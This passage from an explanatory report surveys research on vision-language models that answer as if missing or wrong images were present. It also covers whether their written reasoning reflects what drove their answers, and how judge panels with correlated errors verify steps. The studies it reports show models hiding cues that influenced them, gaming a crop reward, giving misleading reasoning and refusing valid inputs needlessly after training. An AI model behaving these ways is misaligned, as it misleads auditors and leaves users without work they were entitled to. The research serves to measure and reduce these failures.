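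Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers see this as a sign of brittleness, though they acknowledge that some of the replacement images may have been harder to interpret. The result is also some of the best evidence that the models use the images. If GPT-5 had ignored the new images and repeated its old answers, it would have scored at most about 17%, not 51.7%, because the 83% of answers that had been right were now wrong.

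A smaller Italian study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025), used blank images. It took 60 questions that appeared to need the image from Italy's state exam for doctors and ran each ten times per model.

| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
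| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

With only 60 questions, each accuracy is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and Gemini's drop amounts to one or two questions. The selection was also imperfect, since the text of one question described a skin lesion in enough detail for GPT-4o to diagnose it without the picture.

Felizzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had the strongest visual grounding. They also report that its accuracy fell so much largely because it refused to answer when the image was blank. In the Microsoft tests, the same model scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, again because of refusals. Refusing is correct, but it shows only that the model detected the blank image, not how much it uses a real one. To measure both, an evaluator has to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

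### Why ordinary training permits this

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offered an explanation based on how models learn. Training penalises a model when it gives the correct answer a low probability. The researchers compared the average penalty for two ideal models, one that makes full use of the image and one that ignores it. Their first proposition is that the difference between the penalties equals

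I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H stands for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer still is given what the model knows. In plain words, ignoring the image costs a model exactly as much as the image would have told it beyond the question. If the question nearly gives the answer away, that cost is close to zero.

Suppose a model trains on cut-off questions in which the stamp always determines the correct month, and 99% of late-December sales belong in December. A model that ignores the stamp and always gives December a probability of 99% is only 0.08 bits per question worse than a perfect one. If December and January were equally likely, the difference would be a full bit. Training therefore only weakly rewards reading the stamp, even though a model that ignores it will miss every misdated sale.

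The proposition shows only that ordinary training doesn't rule out a model that ignores images, not that training produces one. In practice, models do learn to read documents.

The second proposition concerns missing images. Ordinary training pairs each question with its own image, so the penalty never depends on how the model responds to a blank page or the wrong scan. The researchers suppose that, without the right image, the model averages over the images that usually come with such a question and in effect answers about the most likely one. People tend to collect medical images because they show something wrong, so the most likely image would often show disease. This fits the bias that Asadi and colleagues found. The averaging is an assumption, and nobody has yet observed it inside a model.

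### Training models to decline

If the trouble is that models never practise with missing or wrong images, an obvious remedy is to train them on such cases. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a method called TIDE. In the first stage, the projector that feeds the language model learns to match each question with its own image rather than with others. In the second stage, the language model is given each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. It learns to answer when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases.

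They applied this to ten open models, some more than once with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. When the image was blank or wrong, the models answered as if it supported the question 45% to 88% of the time before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. On MMStar, a benchmark built separately, one model's rate fell from 38% to 5% with almost no change in accuracy.

The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that they trained four times, show where the method works and what it costs:

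| Image | Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training helped least when the wrong image came from the same field, as another customer's delivery note would. It also caused needless refusals at an unpredictable rate, from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, which differed only in their random seed, and 44% in one run of another model. A firm whose model refuses 1,500 of 10,000 good scans may well prefer the old model. The researchers could make refusals less likely after training, but this led to more mirages.

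The mirage rate depends heavily on the exact training examples. Training with right images alone raised the rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank pages but left the rate at 92% for both kinds of wrong image. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image hardly helped, leaving the overall rate at 77%. A vendor's demonstration that its product catches blank pages is therefore weak evidence that it will catch misfiled ones.

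The theoretical support for TIDE is weaker than the experimental support. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the image can't be optimal when training contrasts right and wrong images in a certain way. But TIDE's first stage uses a simpler contrast that the proof doesn't cover. In a preliminary study, they trained a model with the contrast from the proof, and mirages stayed near their original level.

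Ahmed and colleagues also checked how to count mirages, which affects most of the figures in this field. Asadi and colleagues used a language model judge that saw only the response and counted a mirage unless the response mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt. Ahmed and colleagues had people label a sample of responses, and the labels implied a mirage rate of 39% for the untrained Qwen model. A judge that read the response and a description of the image gave a rate of 45%, while one that saw only the response gave 74%. The response-only judge often counted a mirage even when the model had correctly pointed out that the image was unrelated. Both judges agreed well with people on blank images. The Phantom-0 results, where there was no image, are therefore more trustworthy than the same kind of judge's rates for wrong images.

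### Detectors and internal probes

A firm that rents a model from a vendor can't retrain it, but it can put a detector in front of the model to check whether the image is relevant to the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image. The detector compares the question with patches of the image at each layer of CLIP. The idea is that the best-matching patches will fit the question more and more closely in the later layers if the image is relevant, but not otherwise.

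The researchers tested the detector on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest had a blank or wrong one. The detector let through about 10% of the blank and wrong images. A fuller version, which also checks for blank pages and asks the model whether the image fits, let through 8% to 10%, classified more pairs correctly overall, and added about 6% to the running time. The layer-by-layer comparison seems to matter less than the researchers' original idea suggests, since CLIP's final match score alone separated right from wrong images about as well.

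Like TIDE, the detector works poorly with images of the same kind. When a question about one patient's chest X-ray was paired with another patient's, the detector's score did no better than chance. Delivery notes from one supplier also look alike, so comparing the invoice number on the note with the one in the question would probably be a better safeguard. A detector also can't show whether the model reads the right image correctly.

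Ahmed and colleagues tested both detectors and training on the Qwen model. A simple detector based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, let through as few mirages as TIDE, with slightly fewer needless refusals. But the TIDE-trained model correctly answered 45% of the questions with valid images, compared with 38% for the model used with the detector, because a detector can only discard answers, not improve them. The Qwen model had the lowest mirage rate to begin with. On most of the other models, training left fewer mirages than the detector did for the same number of needless refusals.

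Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirage inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer. They trained the probes to distinguish mirage-like responses from grounded ones when the image was present, using pairs with the same image and only slightly different wordings of the question. On radiology questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance would give 50%. A classifier given only the text of the response was right about 60% of the time, so the activations contained some information that the text didn't.

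Probes that compared activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the labels came from much the same comparison. The researchers had labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. These labels also share the mirage score's weakness, since a model can give the same answer both times and still have read the image.

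Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the second, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. If they are right, rewriting questions so that the text reveals less would address only the first kind. Their evidence is that the probes worked better on radiology questions, where the text contains little information, than on two benchmarks with more informative text. They present this as a hypothesis, and testing it would mean altering the activations to see whether the answers change.

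### Newer models

All the frontier models in the Stanford, Microsoft and Italian studies date from 2025 or earlier, but Miah and colleagues included three newer ones. The rates below are for blank and wrong images only, calculated from their figures for all requests.

| Model | Answers without expressing doubt | Accepts the image when asked to classify it | Gets past the full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
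| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |

A text-only judge produced the first column, so its figures are probably well above what people would have counted. Still, the difference between the first two columns suggests that these models can often tell that an image is wrong but don't mention it unless the prompt raises the question. The weaker open models in the study mostly failed even when asked directly.

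How much the image matters depends strongly on the material. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions with and without images. These are averages over the five:

| Material (benchmark) | Right without image | Right with image | Declined without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
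| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 34% | 88% | 23% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| Clinical cases (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

The figures are rough, partly because the accuracies exclude the 79% of questions without images for which GPT-5.5 returned nothing. But the contrast is too large for that to explain. A case history often points to the diagnosis, whereas nobody can guess the total on an unseen invoice. The medical results therefore don't transfer directly to documents, though a document question with only two plausible answers, such as December or January, is closer to the medical case than to DocVQA.

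A harder test leaves the image in place and removes one essential part of it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) did this with 452 images and asked nine models whether the part was visible. On the original images, the models were right at least 94% of the time. On the edited ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered that the part was not visible in 70% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 47%. Three human annotators were right in 98% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol reported the missing part as plainly visible in 36% of the edited images. In paperwork, a model making the same error could report a stamp on an unstamped delivery note because delivery notes usually have one.

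## Whether the written reasoning reports what the model saw and used

If a model wrongly detects a stamp on an unstamped delivery note, it will usually reason as if the stamp were there, and its reasoning will look much like reasoning from a real stamp. In the extreme case, called mirage reasoning, the model reasons about an image it was never given. Even when the model has the right scan, its chain of thought can misdescribe the page, or describe it correctly while the model bases its answer on something else.

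### True of the page, or behind the answer

Take the earlier case of a note stamped 3 January and an email about a late truck, where the model answers "January".

| What the model writes | What led to the answer | True of the page? | Reports what led to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The stamp reads 3 January" | The stamp | Yes | Yes |
| "The stamp reads 8 January" | The stamp, misread | No | Yes |
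| "The stamp reads 3 January" | The email | Yes | No |
| "The stamp reads 8 January" | The email | No | No |

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, call reasoning perceptually faithful if it agrees with the image and behaviourally faithful if it agrees with the model's actual decision process. They argue that some reasoning is faithful in both ways, some in either one alone, and some in neither.

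An auditor can check whether the sentence describes the page correctly by looking at the scan. To find out whether the stamp or the email led to the answer, the auditor has to run an experiment, such as changing the stamp and asking the model again.

### Judging each step against the image

A second model can mark a chain sentence by sentence. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had Claude Sonnet 4 do this for small open models. The judge first describes the image for itself, then splits the chain into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning. "The stamp reads 8 January" is a perception step, so the judge compares it with the image. "So the sale belongs in January" is a reasoning step and gets no mark, because it makes no claim about the image. The measure is

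unfaithful perception rate = false perception steps ÷ all perception steps

The judge found 8% to 22% of perception steps false on three benchmarks for ThinkLite-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters. The rate on MMEvalPro was 13.4%. If errors were independent, a chain with three perception steps would contain at least one false step about 35% of the time at that rate (1 − 0.866³). The real share is probably lower, because errors seem to cluster, and one chain contained eight. True descriptions also didn't guarantee right answers. On the benchmark MMVP, the judge accepted about 92% of the model's perception steps, but only 35% of its answers were right.

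To check the judge, two people, both authors on the paper, labelled 300 chains. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with them was 0.93 for the number of perception steps in a chain and 0.69 for the number of false ones. On science questions, agreement on the number of false steps fell to 0.56, below the 0.6 the researchers consider acceptable. Because the comparison used counts, the judge and a person could both report one false step in a chain but have flagged different steps. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to certifying a particular sentence.

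Li and colleagues use object detection instead. A language model lists the objects that each step mentions. One vision model then estimates the probability *p* that an object is in the image, and another tries to locate it, with confidence *g*. The combined score is

c = 0.7*p* + 0.3*g*

An object with a value above 0.6 counts as present and scores 1, one with a value below 0.4 counts as absent and scores 0, and any other object's score is its value. Averaging these scores over objects and then over steps gives the score for the chain. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 46% to 48%.

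This would be a poor check on a delivery note because it tests only whether an object exists. "The stamp reads 8 January" would pass as long as the page had a stamp, even if the date were wrong. The human check was also narrow. Twenty-five people confirmed that the language model listed objects accurately, with 99.4% precision, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale human evaluation of the faithfulness scores.

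### Image pairs with known differences

Written reasoning is easier to judge when the researchers have set the facts themselves. For SPD-Faith Bench, a spot-the-difference test, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) used software to recolour, remove or move objects in photographs. People then inspected every edited pair and wrote down the differences. Of the 3,000 pairs, 1,000 have two to five differences.

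The model first reports how many differences there are. The next prompt takes that number as given and asks the model to find them. GPT-4o compares each claimed difference with the list of real ones, and the score is

faithful reasoning = claimed differences that match a real one ÷ all claimed differences

Suppose a bus has changed colour, a dog has disappeared and a chair has moved. If a model reports three differences and lists the bus, the chair and a hat that didn't change, its count is right but its reasoning scores 67%.

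GLM-4.5V, an open model, did best of the 12 models tested, scoring 92.5% on detecting differences but only 58.3% on faithful reasoning. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.7% and 40.4%.

Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", which is probably too strong. A model can detect that something has changed without being able to identify what, and a prompt that assumes its count is correct may lead it to list that many differences anyway. The meaning of the detection score is also unclear, because the paper describes it both as how often a model detects any difference and as how close its count is to the true one. The second description doesn't fit the results, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the exact count for 65% of pairs but scored only 43% on what should be a more lenient measure.

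The faithfulness score is easier to interpret, but it depends on GPT-4o as the grader. When GPT-4o took the test, most of the differences it claimed were false. Grading is easier than taking the test because the grader has the list of real differences.

Another part of the benchmark uses pairs of pictures with one difference and asks both "Are the two pictures the same?" and "Are the two pictures different?" GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5% of easy pairs and 23% of hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 17% and 38%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on hard pairs (12%) than on easy ones (23%), apparently because it missed the hard differences with either wording. An auditor who asks a question both ways therefore can't take consistent answers as proof that the model saw the detail.

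### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

These measures all assess whether the reasoning matches the image. Researchers test whether a step affects the answer by altering the step and checking whether the answer changes.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the reasoning of two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, whose chains alternate between text and enlarged crops of the image. In one condition, GPT-4o inserted a single mistake into the text, such as the wrong colour for the object in question. In the other, the researchers replaced the crop with a different part of the same image. The test questions came from two benchmarks, V* and HR-Bench 4K, and were about small details in large photographs.

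| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy, false text | Change in accuracy, wrong crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | −13.1 points | −1.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | −8.2 points | −1.6 points |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 points | −0.8 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 points | −0.1 points |

None of the crop effects in the table was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their own reasoning chains.

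The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a crop displayed next to an answer is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. When the researchers swapped a crop, they left the full image and the text in place, and the text might already have stated what the original crop showed. A model could therefore have relied on the correct crop and still had other ways to reach the answer. The text wasn't decisive either. When the researchers put a false statement in it, DeepEyes' accuracy on V* questions fell from 89% to about 76%, so most of its correct answers stayed correct.

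Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put the false statement at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue freely. For example, the reasoning might begin "The stamp reads 28 December" when the image shows a January stamp. They tested ten open models with up to 35 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model could answer without interference. As a control, they inserted a sentence with no factual content. They also repeated the test with a written description or data table in place of the image.

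| Material | Right after a neutral sentence | Right after a false sentence | Right after a false sentence, with the evidence as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 96% | 69% | 79% |
| Printed maths problems | 94% | 78% | 87% |

On photographs, the models gave the specific wrong answer implied by the false sentence 46% of the time, so they rarely recovered by chance. A high probability of answering correctly without the false sentence didn't help much. On photograph questions where that probability was above 99%, the models recovered only 47.5% of the time.

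The models did better on charts and printed problems, which are closer to paperwork than photographs are. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number often contradicts other printed evidence, whereas a wrong colour is as plausible as the right one. A wrong date on a delivery note could be either kind of error, since December is as plausible as January unless something else on the page contradicts it. Results also varied widely between models. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of photographs and 98.5% of charts, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on 16% and 39%.

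The results show that what a model writes early on can determine its answer. That makes the text worth reading, but a misread date in the first line may go uncorrected even though the model still has the scan. However, a sentence that researchers insert isn't quite the same as one the model writes itself. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which tests medical models, treats a model's tendency to go along with whatever text it receives as a confound, and tries to separate it from the model's use of its reasoning. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence into the user's question, some models followed it more often and others less.

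### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Scanned paperwork often has ticks, highlighting or an earlier reviewer's notes on it. A model might follow one of these marks and never mention it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models mention misleading cues in images less often than explicit cues in text.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added marks to images to endorse a wrong answer. On 50 scenes of coloured shapes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could solve without the marks, the model followed the mark 44 times and did not mention it in 40 of those cases. When the researchers also added a misleading hint to the question, the model gave the wrong answer 49 times but left both cues unmentioned only six times.

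The model's reasoning had become more open, but its answers had become slightly worse. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned the written hint but not the mark on the image. An auditor reading those 35 would have found the hint's influence and probably not looked for another.

In a comparison on 40 scenes, prompting the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced unmentioned influences from six to none, but the model still gave the wrong answer 39 times. Newer models may be less susceptible to cues. Qwen3.5-9B followed the image mark in only eight of 48 scenes, although adding the written hint raised that to 24.

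A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned a cue. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 responses, and the model's judgments matched their agreed labels in 54 of 55 cases for image marks and all 58 for text hints. It is clearly easier to judge whether a response mentions a mark than whether it describes an image accurately.

### Why the reasoning drifts from the image

One proposed cause is fading attention. In a language model, attention weights control how much each new word draws on each earlier part of the input, including the image patches. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL gave the image little weight in its early layers, where much of the attention went to the system's standing instructions. The weight on the image fell further as the reasoning chain grew, and the decline was steeper on maths problems, which need longer chains. If this is the cause, a model might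 read the stamp correctly but draw on it less and less as it works through the contract.

The evidence that fading attention to the image causes these errors is mixed. Lv and colleagues also found cases where the model attended to the right part of the image and still described it wrongly. Lyu and colleagues found that models which adopted a false statement kept attending to the object it described but almost never questioned the statement. Forcing more attention onto the image while the model wrote its answer didn't help. Fading attention may explain some errors in long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't explain why a model fails to check its first sentence.

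Liu and colleagues attribute the unhelpful crops to training. Training rewarded DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner for correct answers and for including crops in their reasoning, whether or not the crops were relevant. A model trained this way can get the full reward by cropping an arbitrary part of the image and working out the answer from the text.

### Repairing the reasoning

Uppaal and colleagues repair false steps as the model writes them. A detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checks each perception step against the image. When it finds a false one, the original model gets up to three attempts to rewrite that step and then continues from the new version. ThinkLite-VL improved on all three benchmarks:

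| Benchmark | False perception steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |

Accuracy didn't always rise. For another model, OpenVLThinker, false steps on MMVP fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%. The repairs also failed often. Of the 5,532 steps the detector flagged, 2,217 (40%) were still false after three attempts, perhaps because the model couldn't make out the detail.

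The method depends on a much stronger model as the detector. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, its rate on MMVP fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%. The detector and the judge that graded the results were both Claude models, so they may miss the same errors, which would make the repairs look better than they are. A repaired chain describes the page more accurately, but an auditor can't see the original misreading unless the firm keeps the first version.

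FaithAct, a method from Li and colleagues, checks objects before it accepts a step and has the model revise any step that scores too low. It raised average faithfulness scores by 6 to 11 points across three models, with little change in accuracy. The same scoring method both guided the revisions and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the detectors accept. FaithAct also added 8 to 11 seconds per answer, or 23 to 31 hours for 10,000 delivery notes processed one at a time.

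Liu and colleagues instead change the reward during training:

reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if a separate model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality is higher for smaller crops. Without minimality, the model learned to crop huge areas, sometimes the entire image, which always contains enough information but doesn't show a reader where to look.

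On V*, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 76% of cases, compared with 41% for the baseline, Pixel-Reasoner. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91% of these judgements. The crops also seemed to affect the answers somewhat more. Swapping them now lowered the score on V* by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the baseline, though the average effect on HR-Bench was still not significant. For someone checking a delivery note, a tight crop around the stamp would be useful even if the model's answer didn't depend on it.

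Fixes to the model's internal workings have had smaller effects. Lv and colleagues combined extra attention to the image with two other adjustments and raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's faithful reasoning from 29.5% to 33.7%. The attention adjustment alone raised it by one percentage point. Lyu and colleagues had more success training models on examples of recovery from a false statement, and the models also recovered from false statements that were worded differently. Prompting models to check statements, without this training, made them "correct" true ones as well.

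### Using a chain of thought as audit evidence

There is still a good case for keeping the written reasoning. Most perception steps in the study by Uppaal and colleagues were true, even though the models were small, and the experiments with inserted errors show that the text often affects the answer. Even incomplete reasoning can be informative. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point to earlier work in which a hint the model never mentioned still influenced the answer through the written reasoning, so a careful reader might notice the distorted step without knowing what caused it. A reviewer can also check "the stamp at the lower right reads 8 January" in seconds because it gives a location, which the answer "January" alone lacks.

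However, newer models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was difficult to monitor partly because the model could solve problems in fewer written steps. A cut-off test takes only two steps, so a leading model may not need to write anything down to answer correctly. Any explanation it gives might then have little to do with how it reached the answer.

The chain is therefore best treated as a list of claims to check. The sentence "the stamp reads 3 January" adds nothing to the scan as evidence of when the goods arrived, because the model got the date from the scan or from somewhere less reliable. The evidence is the scan itself, together with a reviewer's or a tested tool's reading of it. The chain can guide that check, but it can't support a statement such as "the model based its answer on the delivery note". The email may still have influenced the answer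 even if the chain doesn't mention it.

A firm that wants to make that statement has to test it. Changing the stamp to 28 December and leaving the email in the file is a better test than removing the email, because without the email the model could fall back on the stamp. If the answer changes to December across a good number of such files, the stamp outweighs the email. If the answer stays at January while the reasoning still cites the stamp, the explanation is false in that case, and the tool could miss a misdated sale whenever something else in the file suggests a different month.

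## Checking each step with other models, tools and links to evidence

Nobody can check every claim in a model's written reasoning on 10,000 delivery notes by hand. A firm can use other models to judge whether a step looks right, and ordinary programs to add up a total or check whether a date falls before the year-end. It can also require evidence links, which tie each claim to part of a page or a few seconds of a recording so that a person can check it quickly. Researchers call a model, program or person that does this checking a verifier.

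Each of these checks can miss an error. A judge model can also misread the stamp, a program uses the date the model extracted even if that date is wrong, and a link shows where to look but not whether the claim is true.

### Three judges and a consensus score

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that checks a chain of thought while a model is writing it. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes three candidates for each step, and three judges score every candidate from 0 to 1. The visual judge checks whether the image supports the step, the logical judge whether it follows from the earlier steps, and the contextual judge whether it stays relevant to the question. All three judges are also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each with different instructions, and none has access to the others' scores.

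The method then moves each judge's score part of the way towards the others:

adjusted score = (average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × original score) ÷ (1 + λ)

The number λ controls how strongly a judge's score resists adjustment. The researchers set it at 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge, so that an objection based on the image counts most. Each adjusted score depends on the other two, so a program solves the three equations together.

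A candidate passes if the average adjusted score is above 0.6 and the scores lie, on average, less than 0.1 from that average. Suppose a candidate says "The stamp reads 8 January" when the stamp reads 3 January, and the visual judge notices:

| Judge | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Logical | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Contextual | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The average is 0.66, which is high enough, but the scores lie 0.12 from it on average, so the method rejects the step. A rule that looked only at the average would have let it through. (The paper's main text says that the adjustment never changes the average. Its supplement shows that this holds only when the judges are equally stubborn, and here the average falls from 0.70 to 0.66.)

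If several candidates pass, VERDICT adds the one with the highest average to the chain. If none passes, which happened on about 15% of steps, it continues with the candidate that best balances score and agreement. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, VERDICT answered 48% of questions correctly when at least one step had no passing candidate, compared with 59% overall. An audit firm would probably do better to stop at such a step and refer the case to a person.

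The published pseudocode also adds the first step to the chain without judging it, and the judges then treat earlier steps as correct. Reasoning about a delivery note could easily begin with the date, and an error there could go unchecked, so a firm would need to have the first step judged too before using the method.

### What the judges add, and what they cost

These are averages over six benchmarks:

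| Method | Right answers | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 66.3% | 1.0× |
| Three candidates, random choice | 66.9% | 3.0× |
| Three candidates, highest average score | 68.7% | 3.8× |
| VERDICT | 70.2% | 3.8× |

VERDICT gained 3.8 points on average, and between 1.6 and 6.0 on individual benchmarks. Averaging the judges' scores accounts for 2.4 of the 3.8 points, so the consensus calculation adds about 1.4. Each step takes three calls to write candidates and nine to judge them. A chain with five checked steps needs 60 model calls instead of five, but the running time increases less than twelvefold because each judging call outputs only a number.

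Disagreement among the judges is a fairly weak sign of error. When one candidate step from a chain that ended in a wrong answer is paired with one from a chain that ended in a right answer, the judges disagree more about the first in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On 3DSRBench, 54% of the candidates that failed only because of disagreement came from chains that reached the right answer, compared with 62% of those that passed.

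The thresholds also need testing on the firm's own material. A setting of 0.6 gave the best average score across five benchmarks, but on 3DSRBench, nearly disabling that threshold raised accuracy from 59.0% to 68.7%, a bigger gain than VERDICT achieved on any benchmark with its standard settings.

*A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, an earlier version published by the same researchers in May 2026, uses the same judges, formula and thresholds. It presents the method as a game in which each judge gets a higher payoff for agreeing with the others and for staying close to its own original score. The adjusted scores are the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which no judge could raise its payoff by changing its score alone. A program calculates them from scores the judges give once, without any negotiation between the judges.

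The May results look much better, with gains of 2.4 to 22.2 points. The largest gain was on CV-Bench-2D, where accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.5%. In the August paper, the same model scores 74.3% on that benchmark unassisted and 79.2% with assistance. Most of the 22-point gain therefore seems to come from a low starting score, and the August figures are the better guide.

### Can models recognise a bad chain?

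VERDICT's results show whether judging improves answers, but a firm also needs to know how well a model can tell good reasoning from bad. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing models a photograph with four short chains of events and asking which chain was valid. Each of the other three contradicted the picture or broke the link between cause and effect.

People chose correctly 87.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, 63.6% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Guessing would get 25%. On a multi-step version, people scored 79.8% and the best model 47.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, scored 46.2% when it answered directly and 61.6% when it reasoned before choosing. Prompting it to reflect on its reasoning lowered the score to 53.0%.

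The benchmark also has a video part, but its results are hard to interpret. At the hardest level, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored exactly 0% on questions with five options, where guessing should get about 20%. Something other than poor judgement, such as the answer format, may explain this. All these models date from 2025, and everyday photographs are very different from stamped paperwork.

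A reviewer usually has to accept or reject a single chain rather than choose among four. *MMErroR* (2026) comes closer to that task by planting one error in an otherwise coherent chain. It sorts the errors into misreading the image, misusing knowledge, misunderstanding the question and reasoning badly. Three rounds of human checks removed chains whose error could fit more than one category, which makes the scores cleaner but excludes ambiguous cases like the stamp reading 03/01.

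### When judges make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the judges always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra judges add nothing. Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of stamps are so smudged that every judge gets them wrong, and independent errors on the other stamps bring each judge's total error rate to 10%.

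| How the errors overlap | Majority wrong | Wrong verdicts on 10,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% | 280 |
| Half of each judge's errors shared by all three | 5.8% | 580 |
| All shared | 10% | 1,000 |

In the middle case, adding more judges would never bring the error rate below 5%, because they would all fail on the smudged stamps.

Vision-language models share many errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on roughly 17,000 questions about everyday photographs. It counted a question as wrong only if the model failed it three times. For each pair of models, both failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one failed. If two models each failed 20% of questions independently, that overlap would be 11%. When both models failed a question, GPT-5 assigned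 their mistakes to the same category, such as counting or reading text, 71% to 76% of the time.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found much the same thing in a larger set of models. The 17 vision-language models, from eight families, voted like 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, shared errors made the majority wrong even though the best single model was right.

The models in these two studies were answering questions, not judging someone else's reasoning. The evidence on judges comes from text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language model judges. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

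effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Nine judges count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *SLMJury* (2026), another study of text, found that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, and that debate between judges made the results worse.

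VERDICT is more exposed to shared errors than its use of three judges suggests, because only the visual judge is asked to check the step against the image. If that judge also reads the stamp as 8 January, it might score the step at 0.9. All three judges would then agree, and the step would pass. This could easily happen because the writer and the visual judge are the same model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when every judge is confidently wrong, but they haven't measured how often that happens.

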